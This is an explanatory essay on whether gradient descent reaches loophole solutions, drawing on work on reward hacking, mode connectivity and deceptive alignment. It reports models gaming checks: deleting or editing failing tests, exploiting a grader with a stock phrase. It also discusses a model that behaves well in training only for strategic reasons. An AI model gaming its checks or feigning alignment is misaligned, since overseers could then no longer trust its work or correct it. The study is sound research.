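# How far gradient descent reaches for loophole solutions in training objectives

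## Objectives, loopholes and local weight updates

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers choose an objective, a number that measures how well the network is doing, and a training procedure then changes the weights little by little to improve that number. Training lowers the objective if it is a loss and raises it if it is a reward.

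A training objective approximates what developers want but cannot specify exactly, so some behaviours score well without being what anyone wanted. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such behaviours only when they are close to what the network already does, or also when they are remote and extreme.

### How the weights change

Almost all modern networks learn by some version of gradient descent. Write θ for the whole list of weights and L(θ) for the loss that the network has with those weights. One step of training is then

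θ_new = θ_old − α ∇L(θ_old)

or, in words, new weights equal old weights minus step size times gradient. The step size α is a small positive number that the developer picks. The gradient ∇L is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved by a tiny amount. Suppose the entry for some weight is 2. Raising that weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.002, so the rule lowers the weight. Grosse, in *Lecture 8*, of a neural-network course at the University of Toronto, describes the same thing geometrically: the gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and the minus sign sends the weights the opposite way. For a reward the sign flips. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset costs too much, so developers usually estimate it at each step from a small sample of the data. This is stochastic gradient descent,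 or SGD, and its steps are noisy but right on average.

For the question of loopholes, the important thing is how little a gradient contains. If δ is a small change to the weights, then

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · δ

and the approximation gets worse as δ grows. Two loss functions that agree in a small neighbourhood of the present weights have the same gradient there, however much they differ elsewhere. So the next step comes out the same whether or not a far better setting of the weights exists a long way off. O'Reilly's *Beyond Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter, compares the situation to that of an ant, dropped at random on the continental United States, that has to find the country's lowest point. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* counts this among the main deficiencies of the whole approach: the objective is global, while the method relies on *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep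 Learning*'s "local properties of the loss function".

For a convex function, local information is enough to identify a global optimum. Such a function is bowl-shaped, and its tangent at any point w never rises above it: L(v) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w) · (v − w) for every v. Where the gradient is zero, this reduces to L(v) ≥ L(w), so w is a global optimum, meaning no other setting of the weights gives a lower loss. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the losses of neural networks generally lack this property. A small gradient therefore does not guarantee that no better solution exists.

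Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, but a training run takes thousands of them or more, and they can add up to a large change in behaviour as long as each one improves the objective. Whether such a gradual path leads from the network's present behaviour to a given loophole matters more than how far away the loophole is.

### Correct outputs and scored attempts

The source of the score also makes a large difference. In supervised training, each example comes with its correct output. In its first phase of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. That is 0.69 when p is one half and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Because the data supply the correct output, training can push the weights strongly toward it even when the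 model would almost never produce it by itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying a correct output. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The model is often called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs or actions, and the grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model. An output that the model never produces receives no score, so it has no effect on the weight update. For example, a run that collects 76,800 responses has only about a 7% chance of including the one-in-a-million output discussed earlier.

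Developers of large models usually apply both kinds of training in turn. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes models that first learn from vast amounts of internet data by supervised training, then learn skills such as mathematics and coding by reinforcement learning.

### What counts as a loophole

A loophole, or exploit, is a behaviour that scores well on the objective but is not the intended solution, meaning the behaviour the designers wanted. Many researchers instead use the terms "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Dharna and colleagues define both as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

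In an everyday case from programming, a developer asks a coding model to repair a program so that all its tests pass. The model can fix the bug, or it can delete the failing test, so that all the remaining tests pass but the bug is still there. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that if passing tests earns reward during training, training reinforces the deletion just as it would reinforce a real repair.

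*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit loopholes by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. In one example, the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test requires that 7 not be prime. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass involves an exploit, such as editing the test or adding a line of code that returns "false" for 7. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set built from real software projects, although its instructions prohibited modifying the tests. Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, so the loophole depended on the models' access to them as well as on the scoring rule.

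These figures describe the behavior of finished models and don't show how training produced the habit. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes learning to exploit a faulty reward during training from exploiting a faulty task description in use, and notes that the second does not always stem from the first.

Loopholes also occur outside reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, an image-translation system that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. The loss penalised differences between the original photograph and the reconstruction. The network encoded details missing from the visible map as a faint pattern of noise, invisible to the eye, and used that pattern to rebuild the photograph. The designers had expected it to learn which kinds of object correspond to one another,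 since a map has no room for every detail of a rooftop. It is easy to imagine training reaching this solution gradually, because hiding even a little detail slightly improves the reconstruction.

### Existence, reach and likelihood

Arguments about loopholes often confuse three questions. The first is whether a loophole exists, meaning that some setting of the weights would score well by the unwanted route. The second is whether it is reachable, meaning that a given training process would arrive at it from a given starting point with realistic computing power. The third is whether it is the likely result of that training.

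Whether a loophole exists is the easiest of these questions to answer, and one nearly always does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls most practical reward functions hackable to some degree, meaning that optimising them can lower the reward the designers cared about. Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers now expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

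Whether training reaches a loophole depends on the starting point and the training process as well as on the objective. Zhao makes a similar point about useful networks, noting that a proof that a compact network can compute some function does not show that training will discover that network. The same must hold for unwanted networks. We therefore can't conclude that training will find a loophole just because the objective has one, or that the objective has none just because training hasn't found one.

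*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that a training setup can contain a large loophole that the model doesn't learn to exploit. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the only grader. The grader that was easiest to fool accepted one stock phrase, which contained no mathematical work, as a correct answer on about 90% of problems. Yet in three runs of 300 training steps against that grader, the model never learned to exploit this flaw or any of the 13 other known flaws. The researchers then added a short round of supervised training beforehand that included such phrases, so that the model occasionally produced them. After this change, the model learned to exploit the grader in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, across seven graders of varying quality, and in none of the runs on easy problems.

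Three of those 21 runs used the same grader as the clean runs and differed only in their starting weights, and the model came to exploit the grader in all three. With the other six graders, the model came to exploit the grader in 9 of 18 runs from the altered start. It did not do so in the three clean runs, but this is weaker evidence than it may look, since 300 steps is short and the model had only about 1.5 billion weights. Those runs do not rule out exploitation in longer training.

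### A network with one weight

A toy example illustrates the role of local information. A network has a single weight w, which starts at 0. The intended solution is at w = 1, where the loss is low (0.10) but not zero. A loophole is at w = 6, where the loss is 0. Between them, the loss rises to a peak of 1.10 at w = 3.

Let the loss be 0.10 + ½(w − 1)² for w < 2, so the gradient is w − 1. With a step size of 0.2, each update is w_new = w − 0.2(w − 1), and training proceeds as follows.

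| Step | Weight | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −1.000 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.360 | −0.640 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.488 | −0.512 | 0.231 |
| 10 | 0.893 | −0.107 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 0.988 | −0.012 | 0.100 |

The weight gradually rises to 1 and stays there because the gradient shrinks to zero. Moving the loophole from 6 to 600, or lowering its loss from 0 to −1,000, would not change any number in the table, because no gradient on the path from 0 to 1 depends on the loophole's position or depth.

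Other changes can let gradient descent reach the loophole. A run that starts at w = 4 ends there because it begins beyond the hump's peak at 3. This peak separates two basins, regions from which gradient descent leads to the same low-loss area. If the hump is flattened so that the loss falls all the way from 0 to 6, the same small steps carry the weight past 1 to the loophole. A step size of 6 would land on it in a single jump, since the gradient at the start is −1, but only by luck, and Grosse warns that overly large steps make training unstable. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* notes that random variation between samples in SGD can knock the weights out of a local minimum. In this example, the noise would have to push the weight from 1 to beyond 3 while the gradient steps kept moving it back.

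This picture may mislead badly when a network has billions of weights. On a line, the only way from 1 to 6 is over the hump, but with more weights there may be a way around it. A point traps the weights only if the loss rises in every direction from it, and a large network has a great many directions. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014), an early study of the paths that SGD takes, found no evidence that local minima slowed SGD in the networks it examined. Grosse likewise tells students that the local optima of neural networks are usually fine in practice.

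Neither observation shows whether training will reach a loophole. "Fine" means that the loss is low, and in the toy example the loss is low at both minima. Training could therefore reach a good score reliably whether it stops at the intended solution every time or goes on to the loophole.

Some argue that a behaviour's better score is in itself a strong reason to expect training to find it, because large networks offer many routes to it and nobody can yet reliably predict which high-scoring behaviours gradient descent will miss. Others argue that each update only adjusts what the network already does, so training won't reach a loophole far from the network's current behaviour, however well it would score, unless the steps towards it also improve the score.

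## Whether arguments for AI risk assume that training finds the best possible score

One familiar argument for expecting trouble from AI training starts with the mismatch between objectives and intentions. In its simplest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The objective differs from what its designers want.
2. The behaviours that score best on the objective are bad.
3. Training delivers the behaviour that scores best.
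4. So training delivers bad behaviour.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people dispute that objectives are imperfect. The weak premise is that training finds the best-scoring behaviour, because gradient descent follows local slopes and isn't guaranteed to find a global optimum. Some critics think much of the worry about AI rests on this mistake. Whether they are right depends on who relied on the premise and how much of the argument holds without it.

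### Why the best score is often a bad outcome

An objective usually includes only some of the things people care about. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, points out that a system optimising such an objective will often push the things left out to extreme values. Suppose a program divides a factory's ten working hours between production and safety checks, and its objective counts only the hours of production. Suppose also that the factory's real worth is the hours of production multiplied by the hours of checks, so an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. Each hour moved from checks to production raises the program's score, so the best score comes from ten hours of production and no checks, where the real worth is zero.

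The checks suffer because they compete with production for time. This objective would create no pressure to change the colour of the factory's walls. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises the further doubt that Russell's claim may fail when an objective requires only plausible values rather than the largest possible ones. For example, a program that had to schedule exactly six hours of production would gain nothing by cutting the checks below four hours.

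*Edge instantiation* goes further than Russell and proposes that most goals anyone might write down or teach have their maximum at a "weird extreme". This is a hypothesis about goals in general, and the factory example illustrates only one mechanism that would make it true.

### Who relied on the claim about training

The claim that training produces the best-scoring behaviour can mean that a trained network acts in whatever way scores highest. It can also mean, more strongly, that the network has adopted the score as its goal and will keep pursuing it in situations unlike those in training.

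One example in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* depends on neither. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI does what people ask, but the most effective way of doing it is unforeseen and destructive. If people ask it to make them smile, it manipulates their facial muscles. The AI understands what they meant, but its goal is to produce smiles.

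In this story the AI already has a goal and does the searching itself. A planner can compare remote options directly, without passing through everything in between, so the limits of gradient descent don't affect it. The story doesn't explain how a neural network would come to have that goal. Anyone who answers "because the developers trained it on a score for smiles" is relying on the claim about training again.

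Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, rejects that answer in his MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not create a mind that tries to minimize that loss. He points to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who use contraception. He also expects a limited search to find minds that merely do well in training before it finds minds that care about the loss. Yudkowsky therefore sees the failure to find the ideal solution as a reason for more worry.

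Yudkowsky argues separately that successfully training a powerful system to pursue its reward would also be lethal, because the system could secure that reward by deceiving or replacing the people who assign it. Showing that training misses the optimum therefore does little to weaken his case, but the case then needs another premise, that the goals training produces instead are also dangerous. The evolutionary evidence for this premise can be disputed. Evolution selected genomes, which only set up the brain's learning process, while gradient descent directly changes the weights that store what a network has learned. Early humans also had no concept of reproductive fitness that evolution could have made them desire, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about human values. These differences weaken the analogy but don't show which goals training does produce.

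Other people have made the assumption, often without noticing. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call it the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and consider it common throughout machine learning. Even the most influential textbook on reinforcement learning, they note, describes agents as having the goal of maximising reward. They reject the assumption by splitting the gap between a trained model's real-world loss and the lowest possible loss into three parts:

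L(trained) − L(best) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops short of the best weights for its data, estimation error because the data are a finite sample, and approximation error because no setting of the weights computes the ideal function. Their total can't be negative and in practice is never zero. Maier and colleagues also treat each part as zero or more, but optimisation error can be negative, because stopping early can improve results on new data.

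This shows that the assumption is literally false, but it reveals little about loopholes, because a network can exploit the objective without reaching the best possible score. In the one-weight network described earlier, with its loophole at w = 6, a run that ended at w = 5.9 would also have missed the global optimum while still exploiting the loophole.

### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the stronger reading of the claim, which is that reinforcement learning will produce "reward optimizers". These are agents that reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. Turner reports that he believed something like this throughout his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

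Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led a network to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward mostly strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the rewards, but on Turner's account it still has no motive to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any computations about getting rewards.

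Some theorems do guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the best policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly updates each entry from the states that can follow it:

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions, of r + γV(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes delayed rewards count for less. A huge reward in a remote state raises the table's entries for the earlier states and actions that lead to it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives twenty steps later is worth about 122 now, which outweighs an immediate reward of 1. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If the theorem applied to an agent, the agent would have to travel there and take the drug. But the theorem holds only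 if the algorithm considers every state and action, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues it, and he too cites evolution. In his simpler example, an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so high reward doesn't show which of these the agent has learned to pursue.

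Turner's argument bears mainly on what agents want and on loopholes they never try. He considers a robot that bumps into the reward button by accident early in training, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. This advice implies that reward would strengthen button-pressing once it happened. Reward would likewise strengthen deleting a failing test once a coding model had done it, whether or not the model cares about reward. In 2023 Turner also limited his argument to a family of methods that adjust the policy directly from scored attempts, and he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it now routinely does.

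*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a later essay by Turner, criticises a plan that the researcher Paul Christiano had described in an interview, which was to find an objective that captures what humans want and then build a system that has adopted it. The plan needs an objective that is safe for a clever system to maximise, and Turner is 95% confident that any candidate will have inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to what its designers meant to measure. He therefore accepts that the best-scoring behaviours are bad, but he denies that designers need an objective without such flaws. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. He also quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who concludes that people should worry less about the extreme optima of their objectives. That advice is sensible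 if training stays away from the regions where the objective goes badly wrong, but the chisel comparison gives no reason to think that it does.

### Whether a better score is a reason in itself

Critics of this position reply that if gradient descent might produce either of two behaviours, the lower loss of one is already a strong reason to expect it over the other. Training may get stuck in a local optimum, but anyone who relies on this should say which optimum will prevent which behaviour. The critics also note that reward and task completion differ in ordinary training because graders make mistakes. A capable model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will then outscore one that simply does the task, and it can find where the two differ without unusual exploration.

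Their counterexample is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its weights started as random numbers. If training could only strengthen thoughts that a network already has, GPT-3 could not have gone from learning statistical associations between words to learning anything like what the words mean.

The reply is that GPT-3 learned from supplied answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour determines which experiences it learns from. For example, an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, for a reward of 1 each, might then face a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it never enters the maze, no update moves it towards blueberries.

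The larger reward has little effect on training when the agent is very unlikely to get it. Let p be the probability that the agent goes for the blueberry and gets it, and let a single weight z control p through a logistic function. If the raspberry is worth 1 and the blueberry 100, the expected reward is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 100, or 1 + 99p, and its gradient with respect to z is 99p(1 − p). The gradient is about 25 when p is one half, but only about 0.0001 when p is one in a million.

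In a more speculative version, the agent stays out of the maze because it foresees that eating the blueberry would change its tastes. This is harder to believe, because an agent that can predict the effects of its own training could presumably also predict the larger reward, and if it planned by predicted reward, it would go and get it. Defenders of the example respond that planning agents choose actions using learned estimates of value, which may continue to favour raspberries.

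GPT-3 is a counterexample to the idea that gradient descent only amplifies what a network can already do. But its training probably had a gradual path to follow, because a slightly better grasp of meaning gives slightly better predictions. A loophole may not offer such a path. For reinforcement learning, the evidence so far favours the rejoinder. In the experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin described earlier, a small model began exploiting a high-reward flaw only after supervised training gave it a start. At least in short runs, the existence of a better score was a poor guide to what that model would learn on its own.

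### Whether training behaves like an adversary

People who worry about AI often recommend the habits of computer security, where engineers assume that somebody will find any flaw they leave. One objection is that training involves no such attacker. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to a safety technique in this way, so a training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time should go on doing so. On this view, it is a mistake to expect training to find the worst exploit that an objective permits. Those who hold the view accept that users attack finished models, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary if training ever produced one.

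Others reply that a search doesn't have to be hostile to return something harmful. Training looks for weights that score well, so it will return a bad program if the objective and data favour one. Another reply is that the better a finished AI system is at working out what is true, the more likely it is to discover that an assumption behind some safety measure is false.

Reinforcement learning can also resemble a security problem, even without a clever opponent. Suppose that on a set of hard problems, a model gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time and a wrong answer that the grader accepts 1% of the time. The grader judges 99% of answers correctly, yet ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers. Training makes those answers more common, so the grader's accuracy falls, and a figure measured before training can be badly out of date afterwards. Still, training builds on mistakes that the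 model already makes occasionally. An attacker searching directly for inputs that fool the grader isn't limited to those mistakes.

### An argument without the global optimum

The case for risk can do without any claim that training reaches an optimum. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards policies with higher scores, and they assume nothing about the path it takes or where it ends. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward that training uses. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for the total proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

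J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy prefers the policy that is really worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy and the owner's true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it never scores a worse choice above a better one among the eight possible combinations of rooms, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen.

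This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, and another cleans it with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the true reward scores the second higher, 1.5 to 0.6. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where all the action probabilities can vary a little in every direction. For such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

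The proof rests on a simple fact about expected reward, which is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) counts how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. Inside an open region these counts can shift in any direction that the environment allows. Unless both rewards point in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Restricting attention to policies that already score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because they also contain an open set. Finite sets of policies do leave room for useful unhackable proxies. Language models, however, choose outputs with probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the theorem's bleaker case seems closer to theirs, even though the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

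With this result, the argument for risk takes a more modest form:

1. The objective prefers the worse of some pairs of behaviours.
2. Training moves the model from a better behaviour to a worse one that scores higher.
3. The loss is serious, and developers don't stop or correct the training in time.
4. So training does serious harm.

The factory example shows how this can happen far from any optimum. From an even split between production and checks, each hour moved to production improves the score. At eight hours of production and two of checks, the factory's worth has already dropped from 25 to 16, even though the program has not yet reached its best score.

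The theorem all but guarantees that an objective contains bad preferences somewhere. It doesn't show that training will produce behavior that follows them, and Skalse and colleagues caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts reversals of any size, including some that would never come up in training. An agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, earning a low proxy score and a high true one, but nobody expects training on dishwashing to produce that result. On how often hacking occurs, they cite 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies and found worse true reward in five of nine settings.

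Maier and colleagues discuss the size of the harm using mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This work treats a model's score as its true value plus an error. If value and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average, so pushing for higher scores still helps. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the highest scores are mostly due to error. Pushing for even higher scores then becomes useless, and in some cases the true value falls without limit.

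Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the objectives of such systems leave so much unconstrained, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise. They acknowledge that nobody can measure the relevant errors in advance, so "plausible default" is more a judgement than a finding. The mathematics applies to the range of models that a training process tends to produce, so an exploit that training cannot reach does not affect the result, however high its score.

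## Basins, barriers and dependence on the path taken

Whether training can reach an exploit depends partly on the networks that lie between the current network and the exploit. In the one-weight example, a hump in the loss separated the intended solution from the loophole, and small steps could not cross it. Researchers who measure the loss along routes between real trained networks usually find a way around such humps, but it is much less clear that training takes those routes.

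### Minima, saddle points and barriers

A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. A saddle point also has a gradient of zero, but some small changes from it lower the loss while others raise it. A mountain pass has this shape, since the ground rises on either side and falls away in front and behind. Gradient descent may slow down near a saddle point, but it can still reach a lower loss.

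A barrier is the amount by which the loss rises on the straight line between two trained networks. Each point on that line is a mixture of the two, weight by weight. With α = 0.6, for example, every weight is 60% of its value in the first network plus 40% of its value in the second. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, give the formula as

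barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = the largest value, over α from 0 to 1, of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

The first term is the loss of the mixed network, and the bracket is the average of the two original losses, mixed in the same proportions. In the one-weight network, the intended solution has a loss of 0.10 and the loophole has a loss of 0. Between them, the loss peaks at 1.10 when α = 0.6. The average at that point is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, so the barrier is about 1.04.

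### Why large networks rarely get stuck

A simple calculation suggests that a flat point in a large network would rarely be a local minimum. If each of 20 directions had an independent, even chance of curving up or down, all 20 would curve upwards less than once in a million times. Real directions aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, note that much of the theory in this area rests on strong assumptions.

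They offer a more concrete explanation, which is that large networks have neurons to spare. Their example is a tiny network that must answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. It can do this with two hidden neurons, A and B, which have different jobs. If A and B swap jobs, the network behaves as before but its weights are different. With only two neurons, every gradual swap passes through networks that get at least one case wrong. A third neuron, C, makes the swap possible without mistakes:

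1. C learns B's job, and the output gradually switches from B to C.
2. B is now idle, so it learns A's job, and the output switches from A to B.
3. A is now idle, so it learns B's old job, and the output switches from C to A.

Good minima can be much harder to reach in small networks. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) examined a network with 136 weights and describes routes on which the loss stays flat and slightly bumpy until it drops suddenly near the global minimum. Gradient descent would have great trouble finding such a minimum, whether it was a loophole or the intended solution. There is no guarantee for large networks either. The review *Model Merging* (2026) points out that the theoretical results ruling out isolated bad valleys do not amount to a general theorem about deep networks.

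### Routes between trained networks

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the same image classifier twice from different random weights. On the straight line between the two results, the error of one type of network rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The researchers then connected the two networks by a route with a single bend, and trained the position of the bend to keep the loss low along the whole route. The loss and the test error stayed nearly constant from one end to the other. Networks a fairly short way along the route already made usefully different predictions, so the function changed along the route as well as the weights.

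Draxler and colleagues independently found similar routes by treating a chain of networks like an elastic band and letting it settle into low-loss regions. In one of their larger networks, the training loss averaged 0.0005 at the ends of the route and 0.0026 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. The barriers shrank as networks became wider and deeper. Researchers call the existence of these low-loss routes mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found that many-dimensional regions of low loss, not just single curves, connect trained networks. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reported low-loss routes between networks that solve physics equations, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*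 (2026) studied mode connectivity in models that generate data.

Two training runs can end at solutions joined by a straight path of low error if they share their early training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each on the data in a different random order. They measured the barrier between the copies as the highest error, rather than loss, along the straight line between them, minus the average error of the two ends. When they copied the network before any training, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. When they copied it after 3% of training for a small image network, or 20% for a larger one, the barrier almost disappeared. The result was the same when they gave the later copies a full-length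 training run after the split, so it was not due to the copies having less time to diverge.

Early training can therefore determine which region a run ends in. This matters for loopholes only if models in different regions behave differently.

### Different behaviour at the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The models that did worst on these pairs had apparently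 learned to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first.

Some variation between runs comes only from the finite number of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. For the smaller size, the error had a standard deviation across runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the wider population of questions. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences between runs were mostly real. A spread of 66 points is far too wide to be noise from a finite test set.

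Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers between McCoy's 100 models and found two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them. The larger group, of 88 models, averaged 30.1% on questions designed to catch the word-overlap shortcut, while the other 12 averaged 9.6%. The two groups were only half a point apart on the ordinary test. Models in the larger group also tended to use a shortcut. They accepted any complete clause from the first sentence, and so concluded from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

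Longer training did not reliably improve the weaker models. On a related task, some models near the edge of their group moved towards the better group, but those near the centre became more firmly settled in their own. This pattern may not hold for other models. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups and did better on the word-overlap questions.

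*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that were deliberately trained to differ. The researchers added a small box to photographs, and its position gave away the correct label. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while networks trained on plain pictures ignored it. A curved low-loss path connected the two kinds of network, but a straight one did not. Because the two kinds had different training data, this doesn't show that runs on the same data would split in the same way.

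The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut from a network trained on pictures, 60% of which had boxes. They fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with a method that adds two terms to the loss. One term pushes the weights to a place where a barrier separates them from the original network, and the other makes the network respond similarly to pictures with and without boxes.

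| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The last row shows how often the network still gave the answer the box indicated. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network performed well on plain pictures but still used the shortcut when a box appeared. Training on plain pictures did little to remove the shortcut because it caused no errors on them. A higher learning rate could also remove the shortcut, but the researchers warn that it tends to damage useful features the network had already learned.

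### High and low path dependence

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes two ways training might work. With high path dependence, different runs can end in very different models, depending on what each learned along the way. Predicting the result then requires knowing how many changes a behaviour needs, what must already be in place, and how much each change improves the score. With low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same solution whatever happens early on. The data and the training method's general biases, such as a bias towards simple solutions, then determine the result.

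Hubinger cites McCoy's BERT models as evidence for high path dependence, along with reinforcement learning, where repeated runs of the same setup can succeed or fail. For low path dependence, he cites networks that fail at an arithmetic task for a long time and then switch to an exact solution, and research suggesting that the share of weight space a function occupies largely predicts whether training finds it. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but regards the two as ends of a continuum.

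Under high path dependence, a remote loophole is a danger only if a gradual path leads to it from the network's current position. Early training gives developers a chance to steer, but one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean. Suppose each run has a 12% chance of ending in a bad basin, as in the BERT experiment. Five runs would all avoid it about 53% of the time, and a developer who saw those five might wrongly conclude that the basin didn't exist.

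When path dependence is low, nearly every run will find whichever solution training favours, whether that is the loophole or the intended one. A few runs are therefore a much better guide to the rest, but a loophole's distance from the starting weights offers little protection. Runs can all converge on the same imperfect solution, so low path dependence doesn't mean that training finds the best possible score.

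Hubinger is concerned that a model could behave well in training only as a means to some other goal, and he argues that this could happen whether or not training is path-dependent. In the path-dependent case, he assumes a model that already understands its training and has rough goals that only approximate what its designers want. Correcting those goals would take many changes, each with less benefit than the last, whereas making them long-term would take a short change with a large benefit, because the model would then work out what training rewards and do it for strategic reasons. The resulting model would be only a short path away but very different from what its designers intended. He estimates these path lengths by argument rather than measurement, so the comparison is speculative, but it shows why a solution that is close in weight space need not be mild in its effects.

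### Whether staying in a basin keeps behaviour good

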